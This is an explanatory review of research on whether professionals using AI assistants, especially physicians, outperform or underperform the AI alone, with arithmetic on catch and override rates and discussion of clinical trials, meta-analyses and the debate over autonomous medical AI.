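# Do experts who use AI assistants give worse answers than the AI alone? What limits the quality of joint answers

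## The question and how it is measured

Doctors, lawyers, consultants and other professionals increasingly use AI assistants. These are usually large language models, programs that write text in reply to written questions. Experts using an assistant sometimes score lower than the assistant alone, even though they could match it by copying its answers. For example, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported a median score of 92% for the model GPT-4 working alone on written patient cases, 76% for physicians who could consult it and 74% for physicians who could not. The trial did not measure why physicians using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone, as the clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, so the proposed explanations remain hypotheses.

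The question also matters to companies that build language models, because they pay experts to write the reference answers used to train and test models, and to grade what the models produce. If an expert with an assistant writes a worse reference answer than the assistant would have written alone, the company trains and tests its models against the worse answer. Oversight has the same problem. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that catching harmful model behaviour still ultimately depends on human judgement, for example in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's ratings of outputs steer a model's training. A model trained this way can learn from the raters' mistakes.

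### Conditions and outcomes

Researchers need scores from three conditions. The *unassisted expert* answers with ordinary resources, such as reference works and web search, but no model. The *assisted expert* may consult the model and gives the final answer. In the *AI alone* condition, the model answers the full question, usually from a prompt the researchers wrote, and no expert edits its answer.

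People alone, the AI alone and people using the AI must all answer the same questions under comparable scoring, which is difficult to arrange. Shi and colleagues excluded any task that could not supply a human answer, a model answer and a reference answer in a common format, but they still nearly got the comparison wrong. They scored people as committees, taking the most common answer to each question. On one set of factual questions, the unassisted committees had about seven members, because old data had slipped in, while the assisted ones had about three. Larger committees vote more accurately, so the difference in size made assistance appear harmful. Many other experiments never test the model alone. In a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier experiments) of people working with generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 comparisons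 between assisted and unassisted people, of which only 171 included a score for the AI alone.

That missing score is needed to distinguish two outcomes. *Augmentation* means that the assisted expert does better than the unassisted expert. *Synergy* means that the assisted expert does better than both the unassisted expert and the AI alone. The definitions come from an earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which also describes a research team that ran the same experimental design on several tasks, with equally accurate AI systems. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, people with the AI 69%, and the AI alone 73%. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but they would have done better to copy all its answers, so this task shows augmentation without synergy. When classifying images of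 birds, people alone got 81%, people with the AI 90%, and the AI alone 73%, which shows both augmentation and synergy.

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone's explanation is that someone who is better than the AI at a task is probably also better at knowing when to trust it. This fits the results of the two tasks, but neither experiment tested it.

Augmentation without synergy is also the average result. In the 2024 meta-analysis, which mostly covers older kinds of AI, augmentation averaged 0.64 standard deviations and synergy averaged −0.23. In the 2026 one, the averages were 0.53 and −0.35. An augmentation of 0.53 means that the average assisted score was about half a standard deviation above the average unassisted one. For synergy, the comparison is with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results varied greatly between experiments, and the 2026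 synergy figure rests on those 171 comparisons, which may not resemble the rest. The averages make it unlikely that the physicians' result is an outlier, but they are a poor guide to what any particular profession should expect.

*Complementarity* means that humans and models make different mistakes, so that a good combination could beat either. Some authors use the word as a synonym for synergy, but it is useful to distinguish the potential gain from combining the two (complementarity) from the gain actually achieved (synergy). Shi and colleagues measured complementarity with 3,957 questions from tasks related to AI safety. Unassisted committees of about three paid online workers, who were not specialists, answered 62.5% correctly, and Sonnet, one of the language models in the study, answered 65.3% correctly. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse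 held on 15.5%. A perfect selector, which always picked a right answer if either source had one, would have reached 78.0%. Overall accuracy alone can't show this potential, because two sources with the same score may fail on exactly the same questions, in which case combining them gains nothing.

### Why a better model is harder to check

For questions with one right answer, a short piece of arithmetic decides whether the assisted expert beats the model. Let *a* be the model's accuracy. The *catch rate*, *c*, is the share of the model's wrong answers that the assisted expert puts right. The *wrongful override rate*, *w*, is the share of the model's right answers that the assisted expert replaces with wrong ones. The expert then ends up correct on the model's right answers that survive, a(1 − w), plus the model's wrong answers that the expert repairs, (1 − a)c. Subtracting the model's own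 accuracy leaves

assisted accuracy − model accuracy = (1 − a)c − aw.

The expert adds value only if they fix more answers than they spoil. The two numbers are equal when c = aw/(1 − a). If a careful expert spoils only one right answer in twenty, then w = 0.05.

| Model's accuracy (a) | Model's wrong answers per 100 | Right answers the expert spoils per 100 | Catch rate needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
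| 0.60 | 40 | 3 | 0.075 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 4.75 | 0.95 |

Almost any competent reviewer improves the answers of a model that is right 60% of the time. At 90%, the same reviewer has to find and correct nearly half of the model's errors to match its accuracy, and at 95%, nearly all of them. Above about 95.2%, a reviewer with this wrongful override rate does worse than the model alone, even if they correct every error. They can match it only by overruling it less often when it is right. A reviewer who corrects half the errors of a 95% model can spoil up to about 2.6% of its right answers, or roughly one in forty, without lowering overall accuracy.

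How often people overturn the AI's right answers matters as well as how often they correct its errors. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's verdict, and then gave a final diagnosis. The systems were image and signal classifiers, some of them simulated, rather than language models, but the arithmetic is the same, and both rates can be calculated from the published counts. Radiologists reading knee scans corrected 66% of the AI's errors but overturned 20% of its right answers, and their final accuracy was 77%, three points below the AI's. Endoscopists judging bowel lesions corrected only 42% of the errors but overturned just 5.5% of the right answers, and their final accuracy was 80%, seven points above their AI's. Comparing only the share of errors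 corrected would therefore have favoured the wrong group. A checker who reversed the AI on every yes-or-no question would correct all its errors but also make all its right answers wrong. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes the same point about error detection in general, where rejecting everything would find every fault unless false alarms were limited or penalised.

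Campagner and colleagues also prove a general version. Suppose that the AI is more accurate than the human, and that the final answer always matches their verdict when they agree. Then synergy occurs exactly when the human is right more often than wrong in cases where they overrule the AI. This restates the break-even condition more simply.

The formula treats *c* as constant while the model improves, but it may not be. As a model's errors get rarer, people may find a smaller share of them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how to govern AI output where errors have serious consequences, cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, and infers that checking very accurate output can become more expensive. Effort may fall too. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model a worker with limited capacity who decides how much effort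 to give each project. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI improves the joint result. If the worker overrates it, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a better AI makes the joint result worse. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about people paid to label data with an AI assistant. If their pay depends only on the accuracy of the labels, the cost to their employer of keeping them checking at all grows without limit as the AI improves. Both results are theorems about idealised workers, so they show how effort could fall but not by how much. The labelling model also favours the checker by assuming that people never turn a right answer into a wrong one.

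Checking also takes time and money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when a person should review a machine's reading of a document. In the notation used here, a review is worthwhile when (1 − a)c − aw exceeds the cost of the review divided by the loss from an error. If a review costs 1% of what an error costs, it has to raise accuracy by more than one percentage point. With a = 0.90 and w = 0.05, this raises the necessary catch rate from 0.45 to 0.55.

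These rates are harder to interpret when the assistant is a chatbot, because the formula compares the expert's final answer with the AI-alone answer, which the expert may never have seen. A physician who types in half the case, or asks only about one drug, gets a different reply from the one the researchers got with their own prompt. A wrongful override may therefore mean either that the expert rejected good advice or that the expert never received it. Both count as *under-reliance*, which means rejecting the model's answer, or not seeking it, when it is right. (*Over-reliance* is accepting the answer when it is wrong.) Rejecting good advice and never receiving it call for different remedies, and researchers need a record of the conversation to tell which occurred.

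Many of the trials use questions without a single right answer. Graders mark a longer response against a *rubric*, a list of points that earn or lose marks. Goh and colleagues gave credit for the final diagnosis, but also for each plausible diagnosis, the findings for and against it, and up to three sensible next steps. An expert can therefore score higher than the model without correcting any error, by adding a test that the model left out. But an expert who agrees with a full and correct reply, then writes down only the conclusion and two supporting findings, will lose marks for everything left out. The break-even formula does not apply directly to rubric scores. The nearest equivalent is to compare the marks that the expert adds to the model's answer with the marks that the expert drops. A low score on its own does not show whether the expert judged badly or just wrote less.

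### What would count as a bottleneck

The *bottleneck* is the part of the pair, human or model, whose improvement would raise the quality of the joint answer most. Researchers can find it by changing one part at a time. They can give comparable people models of different strength, then keep the model fixed and change the human's procedure, such as the order of the steps or what the expert has to do with the model's reply. The change that improves the joint answer more points to the bottleneck for that task and that level of model.

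Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, carried out the first half on a large scale. He randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of thirteen language models or with none, and had experienced peers grade the results out of seven. On self-contained analytical tasks, unassisted people averaged 3.52. The models' own grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best exceeded 6. Assisted people's grades stayed around 4.35 whichever model they had, so they improved the weakest models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse. Participants had a reason to aim higher, since a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay.

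Taken at face value, this means that the model did not limit the quality of answers in that experiment. Model progress did affect speed, with each year cutting working time by about 8% across all the tasks. The quality result should be read with a little caution because most participants came from an online recruitment platform, though Merali screened out about 90% of applicants, and the tasks took under half an hour on average in a text-only chat window. A flat line also doesn't show whether the problem was the participants' judgement or the chat window, which the second half of the test is meant to determine.

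There is less evidence for the second half. The closest thing to an overview is a comparison in a 2026 meta-analysis, which found more synergy in experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task than in experiments that did not. Vaccaro and colleagues, who wrote the meta-analysis, rightly call this comparison exploratory, because the experiments may also have differed in other ways. A proper test would give similar groups of people the same model but two different procedures for using it.

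Researchers disagree about what such tests would find. Some think the human is the limit, because experts misjudge when to trust the model and so lose much of the benefit of a better one. Others think the model is the limit, and that joint answers will improve as the assistant does. A third group thinks the limit is how the expert and model work together, so the same people and model would produce better answers with a different procedure.

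## The view that the human is the limit

The plainest statement of this view is a JAMA opinion piece, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026), which argues that an AI working alone is likely to give better care than a physician, even one who uses the AI. The piece argues against the American Medical Association, which prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI assists, and the American College of Physicians, which holds that AI should not replace a physician's decisions. It also argues against the physician Robert Wachter, whose book *A Giant Leap* ranks AI-aided physicians as the highest tier of care and AI-only care as medicine's "economy class".

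They argue that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, "AI alone surpasses human-AI hybrids", and keeping a human in the loop to correct it is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They say that generative AI already equals or beats licensed physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen, because the models keep improving while physicians may lose skills by relying on them. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* quotes their forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for such tasks "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary for clinicians, they make an exception for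 radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there.

Three of the four authors have commercial interests in AI or health care. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, an angry critique in The Medical Republic, says that Ezekiel Emanuel, a health policy professor, is also a venture partner at an investment firm with health care holdings. It adds that some press coverage presented the opinion piece as new research. Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, considers the interests real but unremarkable because he thinks most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. These interests are a good reason to check the evidence, which comes mostly from other people's experiments.

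Many critics accept much of the argument about the five tasks but dispute that those tasks amount to medical care. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, agrees that AI will eventually make sense of messy real cases, but thinks the argument leaves out what physicians offer beyond diagnosing and choosing treatment. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, warns that better scores on measurable steps do not necessarily mean healthier patients. Whether the tests measure the right job is a separate question, discussed later. Even if they do, the claim about correction needs examining.

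### How a correction can do harm

In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel expects doctors' corrections of AI to backfire. He argues that doctors who correct an AI that is right 99.9% of the time can also introduce errors, and that as the AI improves, the doctor's change is more likely to be the mistake. The arithmetic supports his view. Such a model gets one answer in a thousand wrong, so a doctor who fixes that answer but spoils two others lowers the overall accuracy.

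But the models in the studies that he and his co-authors cite are often much less accurate than that. In one, OpenAI's model o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. At that accuracy, a doctor who wrongly changes one in twenty of the model's right answers has to correct only 7.5% of its errors to do as well as the model alone. It is unclear whether doctors could do that. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), a detailed account of the JAMA piece, reports that 20 internal medicine physicians put the right diagnosis first in 15.9% of a subset of the cases. That is above 7.5%, but the cases that o3 missed may be harder than average, and the doctors would also have to recognize which cases those were.

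An expert who is less accurate than an AI overall can still improve its answers by correcting some of them. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases and a doctor on 60. If the doctor overrules the AI on ten cases, fixing six answers and spoiling four, the pair gets 82 right. So to show that correcting the AI does harm, one must also show that doctors choose the wrong cases to overrule.

The JAMA paper gives two reasons to expect this, according to Medical Economics. One is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. It appears in roughly three quarters of studies, and most strongly among highly trained experts. The other is deskilling. Doctors who rely on AI for a task may get worse at it, and therefore worse at judging the AI's work. Researchers have documented some loss of skill among endoscopists who had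 used AI during colonoscopies.

Other physicians worry about the opposite failing, that clinicians will defer to AI too readily. In *Clinician in the loop*, published in The BMJ, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that patients cannot rely on a supervising clinician as a failsafe. They describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's verdict could lead to unnecessary treatment, but it is easier than overriding it. To override it, the endocrinologist has to write a justification for skipping the biopsy, and the patient comes to harm if the AI turns out to be right.

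On questions with one right answer, a doctor who accepts every AI answer gets the same score as the AI, so over-reliance can't explain a lower score. If the JAMA claim is right, doctors must be under-relying on the AI, rejecting its correct answers more often than they fix its wrong ones.

### The GPT-4 trial

Most of the studies described in the summaries of the JAMA piece can't test that claim, because they compare the AI with physicians who didn't use it. In 159 simulated consultations, physician judges rated Google's system AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, against 50% for physicians, and for taking a medical history 85% of the time, against 50%. In 56 difficult cases, Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did. Those physicians couldn't consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet,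 so the gap probably overstates the AI's advantage in a clinic. Results like these support the first half of the claim, that AI alone beats humans alone, but they don't test the second half, about humans who use AI.

Goh and colleagues supply some of that evidence, and the JAMA paper cites their trial's scores of 92% for GPT-4 alone and 76% for physicians using it. The trial took place in late 2023 with 50 US physicians, most of them in internal medicine, of whom 26 were fully trained and 24 were residents. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to have access to GPT-4, through ChatGPT, in addition to their usual resources. Everyone had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The cases came from a collection that has never been made public, so GPT-4 was probably not trained on them.

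Graders who didn't know who had written each answer scored it against the rubric described earlier. The final diagnosis was worth at most two points, while the findings for and against the three possible diagnoses were worth up to twelve in total, and a box left blank earned nothing. A language model fills in every box without getting tired or running out of time, so some of its lead may come from completeness rather than better diagnosis.

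The assisted physicians scored two points higher than the unassisted ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial can't distinguish no benefit from a modest one. On the final diagnosis alone, the assisted group had 1.4 times the odds of being correct, but the interval ran from 0.7 to 2.8.

GPT-4's own score is based on less data. The researchers refined a prompt over several attempts and ran it three times on each of six cases, which gave 18 answers. They then compared the model with the unassisted physicians and found an adjusted lead of 16 points, with an interval from 2 to 30 and a p-value of 0.03. That test does not cover the gap between GPT-4 and the assisted physicians, although their medians also happen to differ by 16 points. In their discussion, Goh and colleagues write that the model did significantly better than both groups, but they report no test against the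 assisted one.

The assisted physicians scored two points higher than the unassisted ones, so in the missing test GPT-4 alone would lead the assisted physicians by roughly 14 points. If the uncertainty was similar, the interval would run from about 0 to 28, which is borderline for statistical significance. GPT-4 probably did outscore the physicians who were using it, but this trial is weak evidence for a general claim about human oversight. Goh and colleagues warn against reading it as a case for diagnosis without physician oversight.

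The result is also dated. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 with stronger models. Of the 50 physicians in the trial, 29 had used a language model less than once a month or never. By March 2026, according to an American Medical Association survey that Southwick cites, 81% of doctors were using AI in their work, counting uses such as documentation, twice as many as in 2023. In the trial, physicians who used a model at least monthly scored five points higher with GPT-4 than comparable physicians without it, while less experienced users gained nothing. Both estimates are too imprecise to rely on, but they are a reason not to assume that physicians in 2026 would lose as much as those in 2023.

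The JAMA article is inconsistent about old models. As epocrates reports, it dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear AI advantage, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT, yet it relies on a trial of GPT-4. This is partly defensible, because if an old model already beats physicians, newer ones presumably do too, whereas an old model's failure to beat them is weak evidence about newer ones. But that defence works only for comparisons between the AI and unassisted physicians, because how much is lost when physicians use the AI depends on their habits as well as on the model.

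### The average over 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides much broader support. It is the published version of the 2024 meta-analysis discussed earlier. Vaccaro and colleagues started with 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept the 74 that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. The table below gives the average synergy, again in standard deviations.

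| Group of comparisons | Average synergy | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Human alone beat AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI alone beat human alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The results, split by whether the person or the AI was stronger alone, are close to the JAMA paper's claim. Adding a person to a stronger AI usually lowered the score, while a stronger person working with the AI scored higher than either did alone. The pairs' scores were therefore not simply the average of their members' scores, which would have been below the better member's score every time.

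Even where the AI was stronger, people did 0.74 standard deviations better with it than without it, though they ended 0.54 below the AI alone. The AI's help therefore took them a little over halfway from their own level to the AI's, but this is a rough estimate because Vaccaro and colleagues averaged the two figures separately. In the GPT-4 trial, the physicians gained two of the 18 points between their own score and the AI's, about a ninth of the way, which is much less than people typically gained in the other experiments.

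The gain for creating content is less certain because it rests on 34 comparisons and its confidence interval includes zero, though the difference between creating and deciding is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing a document or making an image involves some parts that need human insight and some routine parts that the AI does well. It isn't clear that this division helps in medicine. The physicians in the GPT-4 trial wrote free-text answers, which would count as creating under the meta-analysis's definition, and they still scored below the model.

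If experts distrust algorithms more than other people do, they should lose more when the AI is better. But Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in synergy by type of participant, in experiments that included doctors, students and online workers. This is weak evidence, since the experiments differed in many other ways, but it doesn't support the JAMA paper's explanation that experts' distrust drives the loss.

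Reviews confined to medicine report benefits from AI assistance, but they don't show that clinicians with AI generally do better than the AI alone. Most of the 140 studies covered by *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported benefits for human–AI teams. The review notes that the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently, and a reported benefit may mean only that the team did better than the clinician alone, not better than the AI. The JAMA paper cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which physician–AI teams did no better than the AI alone. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* gives figures from what appears to be the same review. Clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians without it, and fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI. The finding that teams did no better than the AI alone counts against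 paying for supervision purely to raise accuracy, but it doesn't show that supervision lowers accuracy.

### Why the average is only a partial guide

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the meta-analysis found no overall effect, in either direction, in the studies from 2022 and 2023. This doesn't prove that the loss had vanished, because an average of fewer studies is less precise. But synergy differed significantly by year of publication and type of AI, and applying the average loss to today's systems assumes that neither matters.

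The typical task was also unlike work with a chatbot. About 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options. In most of these, the AI gave a complete answer and the person decided whether to accept it. An expert using a chatbot may never get the good answer from it, but can also ask for reasons, raise a doubt and get a revised reply, which isn't possible with an image classifier. The search for papers ended seven months after the first language models for the general public appeared, so we can learn little from these experiments about whether such differences make joint answers better or worse overall.

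The loss in joint work occurs with generative AI as well as with older classifiers. Average synergy was negative in Vaccaro's 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI, and Merali's participants made the strongest language models' drafts worse. In MIT Sloan's earlier article, Vaccaro thought generative AI suited collaboration better than previous systems because people can draft, edit and rework with it.

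Stronger models should, if anything, make such losses more common. As models improve, the AI alone beats the human alone on more tasks, and the average loss was largest on tasks of that kind. This is the best argument for taking the old average seriously, but that average, −0.54, combines experiments that gave very different results. About 98% of the variation in synergy reflected real differences between comparisons rather than chance, and much of it remained unexplained after Vaccaro and colleagues had allowed for every feature they recorded.

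Part of the explanation may be that the participants had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and recorded what each experiment gave people to learn from. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Under those conditions, people cannot find out where the AI tends to fail, so they have little basis for deciding when to overrule it.

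Only ten of the papers had conditions where people learned the correct answer after each case. Synergy averaged 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, a difference that Berger and colleagues call tentative. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Synergy then averaged 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may do harm when people can't check them, because they make wrong answers more persuasive, but this is a guess. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways. Only 24 comparisons had both feedback and explanations.

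If Berger and colleagues are right, the human is still the limit in these experiments, but training could raise that limit. It is doubtful how much training could raise it in medicine. They note that learning is harder when feedback is late or unreliable, and many doctors never find out what happened to a patient whose diagnosis they changed.

### Law and advertising

Evidence from other professions is thinner, and some of what people cite for the view doesn't test it. *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?* (Kahn, 2025) reports a comparison on legal research questions by Vals AI, an AI evaluation company. Lawyers, who could use digital search tools, scored 69%, ChatGPT scored 74%, and three specialised legal products scored between 76% and 78%. The scores covered accuracy, the authority of the sources and the appropriateness of the answer. Critics complained that Vals AI left out some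 of the most widely used legal products.

This study compared unassisted experts with AI alone, and the AI won by a much smaller margin than in the GPT-4 trial. Kahn reports no score for lawyers using the AI, and the published figures are consistent with such lawyers scoring either above or below it. They would have scored below the AI if the JAMA paper is right, and above it if a lawyer can spot a misread case or a missing authority.

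Chris Kercher, a litigator whom Kahn interviewed, gave an account that points the other way from the JAMA piece. He said his firm had reversed its old routine, so that an AI now writes the first draft of a legal memo and junior lawyers check the facts and citations. He thinks senior lawyers get the most from AI because they know what to ask for and can quickly judge whether an argument would persuade a particular judge. If he is right, expertise helps people work better with the model, whereas algorithm aversion would make experts work worse with it. But this is one lawyer's impression of his own firm, and nobody scored the memos.

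The advertising result looks at first like the clearest case of harm from combining human and AI work. Business professors at New York University and Emory University tested beauty product adverts made by human experts, adverts made by human experts and then edited by AI, and adverts made entirely by AI. The all-AI adverts did best, raising the click rate by 19% in an online trial. The AI-edited adverts did worst, behind those that humans had made alone.

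But in that experiment the AI edited the humans' work, and the humans had no chance to reject its changes, so the result can't show that human correction spoils good AI work. An AI may do better starting fresh than repairing someone else's design, or its edits may spoil a design that had worked as a whole. Kahn rightly notes that the experiment didn't test adverts made by AI and edited by experts. The AI's advantage also depended on whether viewers knew that AI had made the advert. When they learned that it had, their likelihood of buying the product fell by almost a third.

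### One way of working

The main support for the view therefore comes from the medical trial and the meta-analysis, which mostly tested the same workflow. In the GPT-4 trial, physicians consulted a chatbot however they liked and wrote the answer themselves. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI gave its input and a human then made the final decision. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Synergy in those three averaged 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the average effect could be a gain or a loss. There is good evidence that people often lose some of a better AI's accuracy when they make the final decision on every case, but almost no evidence about other workflows.

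Khosla, who holds the view, allows for this in a companion essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*. He accepts that physicians who enhance their work with AI "may be a perfectly good way to deliver medicine", and asks for experiments that put the AI in control. Such experiments would be worth running, but they would need to include more than one way of involving the doctor. If they compared autonomous AI only with a doctor who can overrule it at will, they would repeat a comparison that the AI has tended to win.

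Chess, which Medical Economics offers as a possible model for medicine, also suggests that humans can remain useful for a time after machines surpass them. An unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had overtaken even the best teams of humans and computers. On that chronology, there were years in between when a human working with a computer played better than a computer alone, even though the computer was already better than any unaided human.

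## The view that the model is the limit

Robert Wachter and the American Medical Association both expect the best care to come from physicians who use AI. Axios reports that the association and the Digital Medicine Society have published a framework in which they expect individual tasks to change with technology, while physicians' lasting responsibilities for human connection, clinical judgement and stewardship of the technology stay much the same. John Whyte, the association's chief executive, said that physicians have to be involved because health care is delivered to people. He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He also doubted that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, which he called an art that AI tools can augment.

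These arguments concern what a physician's job includes and what patients want. A patient with chest pain may well prefer a doctor, but that preference isn't evidence of whether the doctor, the AI or the two together would recognise a heart attack most often. To also be the most accurate, physicians using AI would have to keep most of what it gets right and correct some of its errors.

If they do, joint answers should improve as models improve, and a poor assistant should make its users' answers worse. This is a further inference from the experiments, not a position that a particular group promotes. Wachter and the association defend the AI-aided physician, which is different from claiming that the model limits the joint answer. Several of the experiments also fit the rival views.

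### How closely the joint answer should follow the model

The catch rate, *c*, and the wrongful override rate, *w*, show what to expect on questions with one right answer. Suppose a model's accuracy rises by one percentage point, so that one more answer in a hundred is right. The expert would have repaired that answer anyway with probability *c*, and will now spoil it with probability *w*. For each point that the model gains, the joint answer therefore gains

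1 − w − c

points, provided that the expert treats the better model's answers in the same way as before.

An expert who copies everything has *w* = 0 and *c* = 0, and gains the full point. An expert who ignores the model and is right 60% of the time, whether or not the model is right, has *c* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.4, and gains nothing. An expert with *c* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.05 gains 0.65 of a point. So the model limits experts more when their answers depend more on it.

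Catching more errors, by contrast, helps less as the model improves. Raising the catch rate by one percentage point adds 1 − a points to the joint answer's accuracy, which is 0.4 of a point when the model is right 60% of the time and 0.1 when it is right 90%.

By this arithmetic, buying a better model is a better choice than training a better checker, provided people don't change how they work when the model changes. Merali's participants apparently did change, since better models did not raise their grades. Whether joint answers improve with the model therefore has to be tested.

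### Physicians editing a model's replies

OpenAI ran one of the few experiments that compare physicians working with two generations of model, as part of HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots it published in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic medical conversations in 26 specialties and 49 languages. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scores the answers on about 48,000 criteria, nearly ten per conversation, which cover accuracy, completeness, communication, following instructions and understanding the context. Its scoring agreed with doctors' about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

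Replies that physicians wrote without AI scored lowest. Other physicians edited replies that models had written in September 2024, and their edits raised the scores. Physicians and these older models together therefore did better than either did alone.

By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's newer models, GPT-4.1 and o3, outscored physicians. The Decoder gives no scores for the physicians' replies in either period, but its account suggests that editing no longer improved the models' answers.

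That need not mean assisted physicians had got worse. On the full benchmark, GPT-4o scored 0.32 in August 2024, while o3 scored 0.60. A physician editing GPT-4o's reply would have to raise its score by 0.28 to match an unedited reply from o3. The physicians may have edited other models' replies, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they show how physicians could stop adding anything to a model's replies and still hand in much better replies than before, because the model had improved.

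If so, synergy disappeared while the joint answer improved a great deal, and a company that cared about the quality of the replies should have preferred the later arrangement. Better editing would probably have improved the September 2024 replies less than a better draft did. Edits that add nothing also don't confirm the prediction Emanuel and his co-authors make in JAMA, that corrections make a strong AI's answers worse. For that, the edited replies would have to score below the unedited ones.

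The procedure may have helped the physicians because they started from a complete reply to the full question. A physician using a chatbot can miss good advice by typing in only part of the case.

The marking is a reason for caution. GPT-4.1 marked its own replies as well as the physicians', and a model may give higher marks to its own style even if its marks match doctors' on average. The marking also rewarded completeness, so a busy doctor's short reply would lose marks. OpenAI notes that doctors don't usually write chat-style replies to medical questions, so the test may favour models.

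### Physicians who matched GPT-4

Physicians using GPT-4 did almost as well as GPT-4 alone in a second randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2025), *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, which tested decisions about managing patients rather than diagnosis alone. The trial recruited 92 physicians between November 2023 and April 2024. Nearly three quarters were attendings, meaning fully trained, and the rest were residents. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. In a one-hour session, the physicians worked through up to five written cases adapted from real patients, receiving the information in stages as they would in practice.

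Such decisions often have no single right answer. The researchers give the example of a two-centimetre lump found by chance in a hospital patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may be best if the patient is unlikely to come back, while a scheduled outpatient biopsy may be better if the health system can ensure follow-up. If the patient has a limited life expectancy, repeated scans may be enough.

The assisted physicians scored 43.0% on average, the unassisted ones 35.7% and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and cases, access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 0.9 points higher than the assisted physicians, but the interval ran from −7.2 to 9.0, so the physicians may have matched the model, beaten it by several points or fallen well short of it. GPT-4's score comes from only 25 answers,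 five for each case.

On raw average scores, access to GPT-4 closed about nine tenths of the gap between physicians working without it and the model alone. In the group's earlier trial on diagnosis, it closed about a ninth of the gap. The two trials tested similar physicians with the same model at about the same time, so a general distrust of algorithms among doctors, or anything about GPT-4 that applies to every task, can't easily explain the difference. Unless much of the difference is chance, the kind of question or the way answers were marked must also have mattered.

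Part of the gain came from physicians writing more. Graders gave credit for appropriate answers but did not deduct points for wrong ones, and longer responses tended to score higher. When the researchers adjusted for length, the benefit of GPT-4 fell from 6.5 points to 3.7. The assisted physicians also spent about two minutes longer on each case, but most of the benefit remained after adjusting for time.

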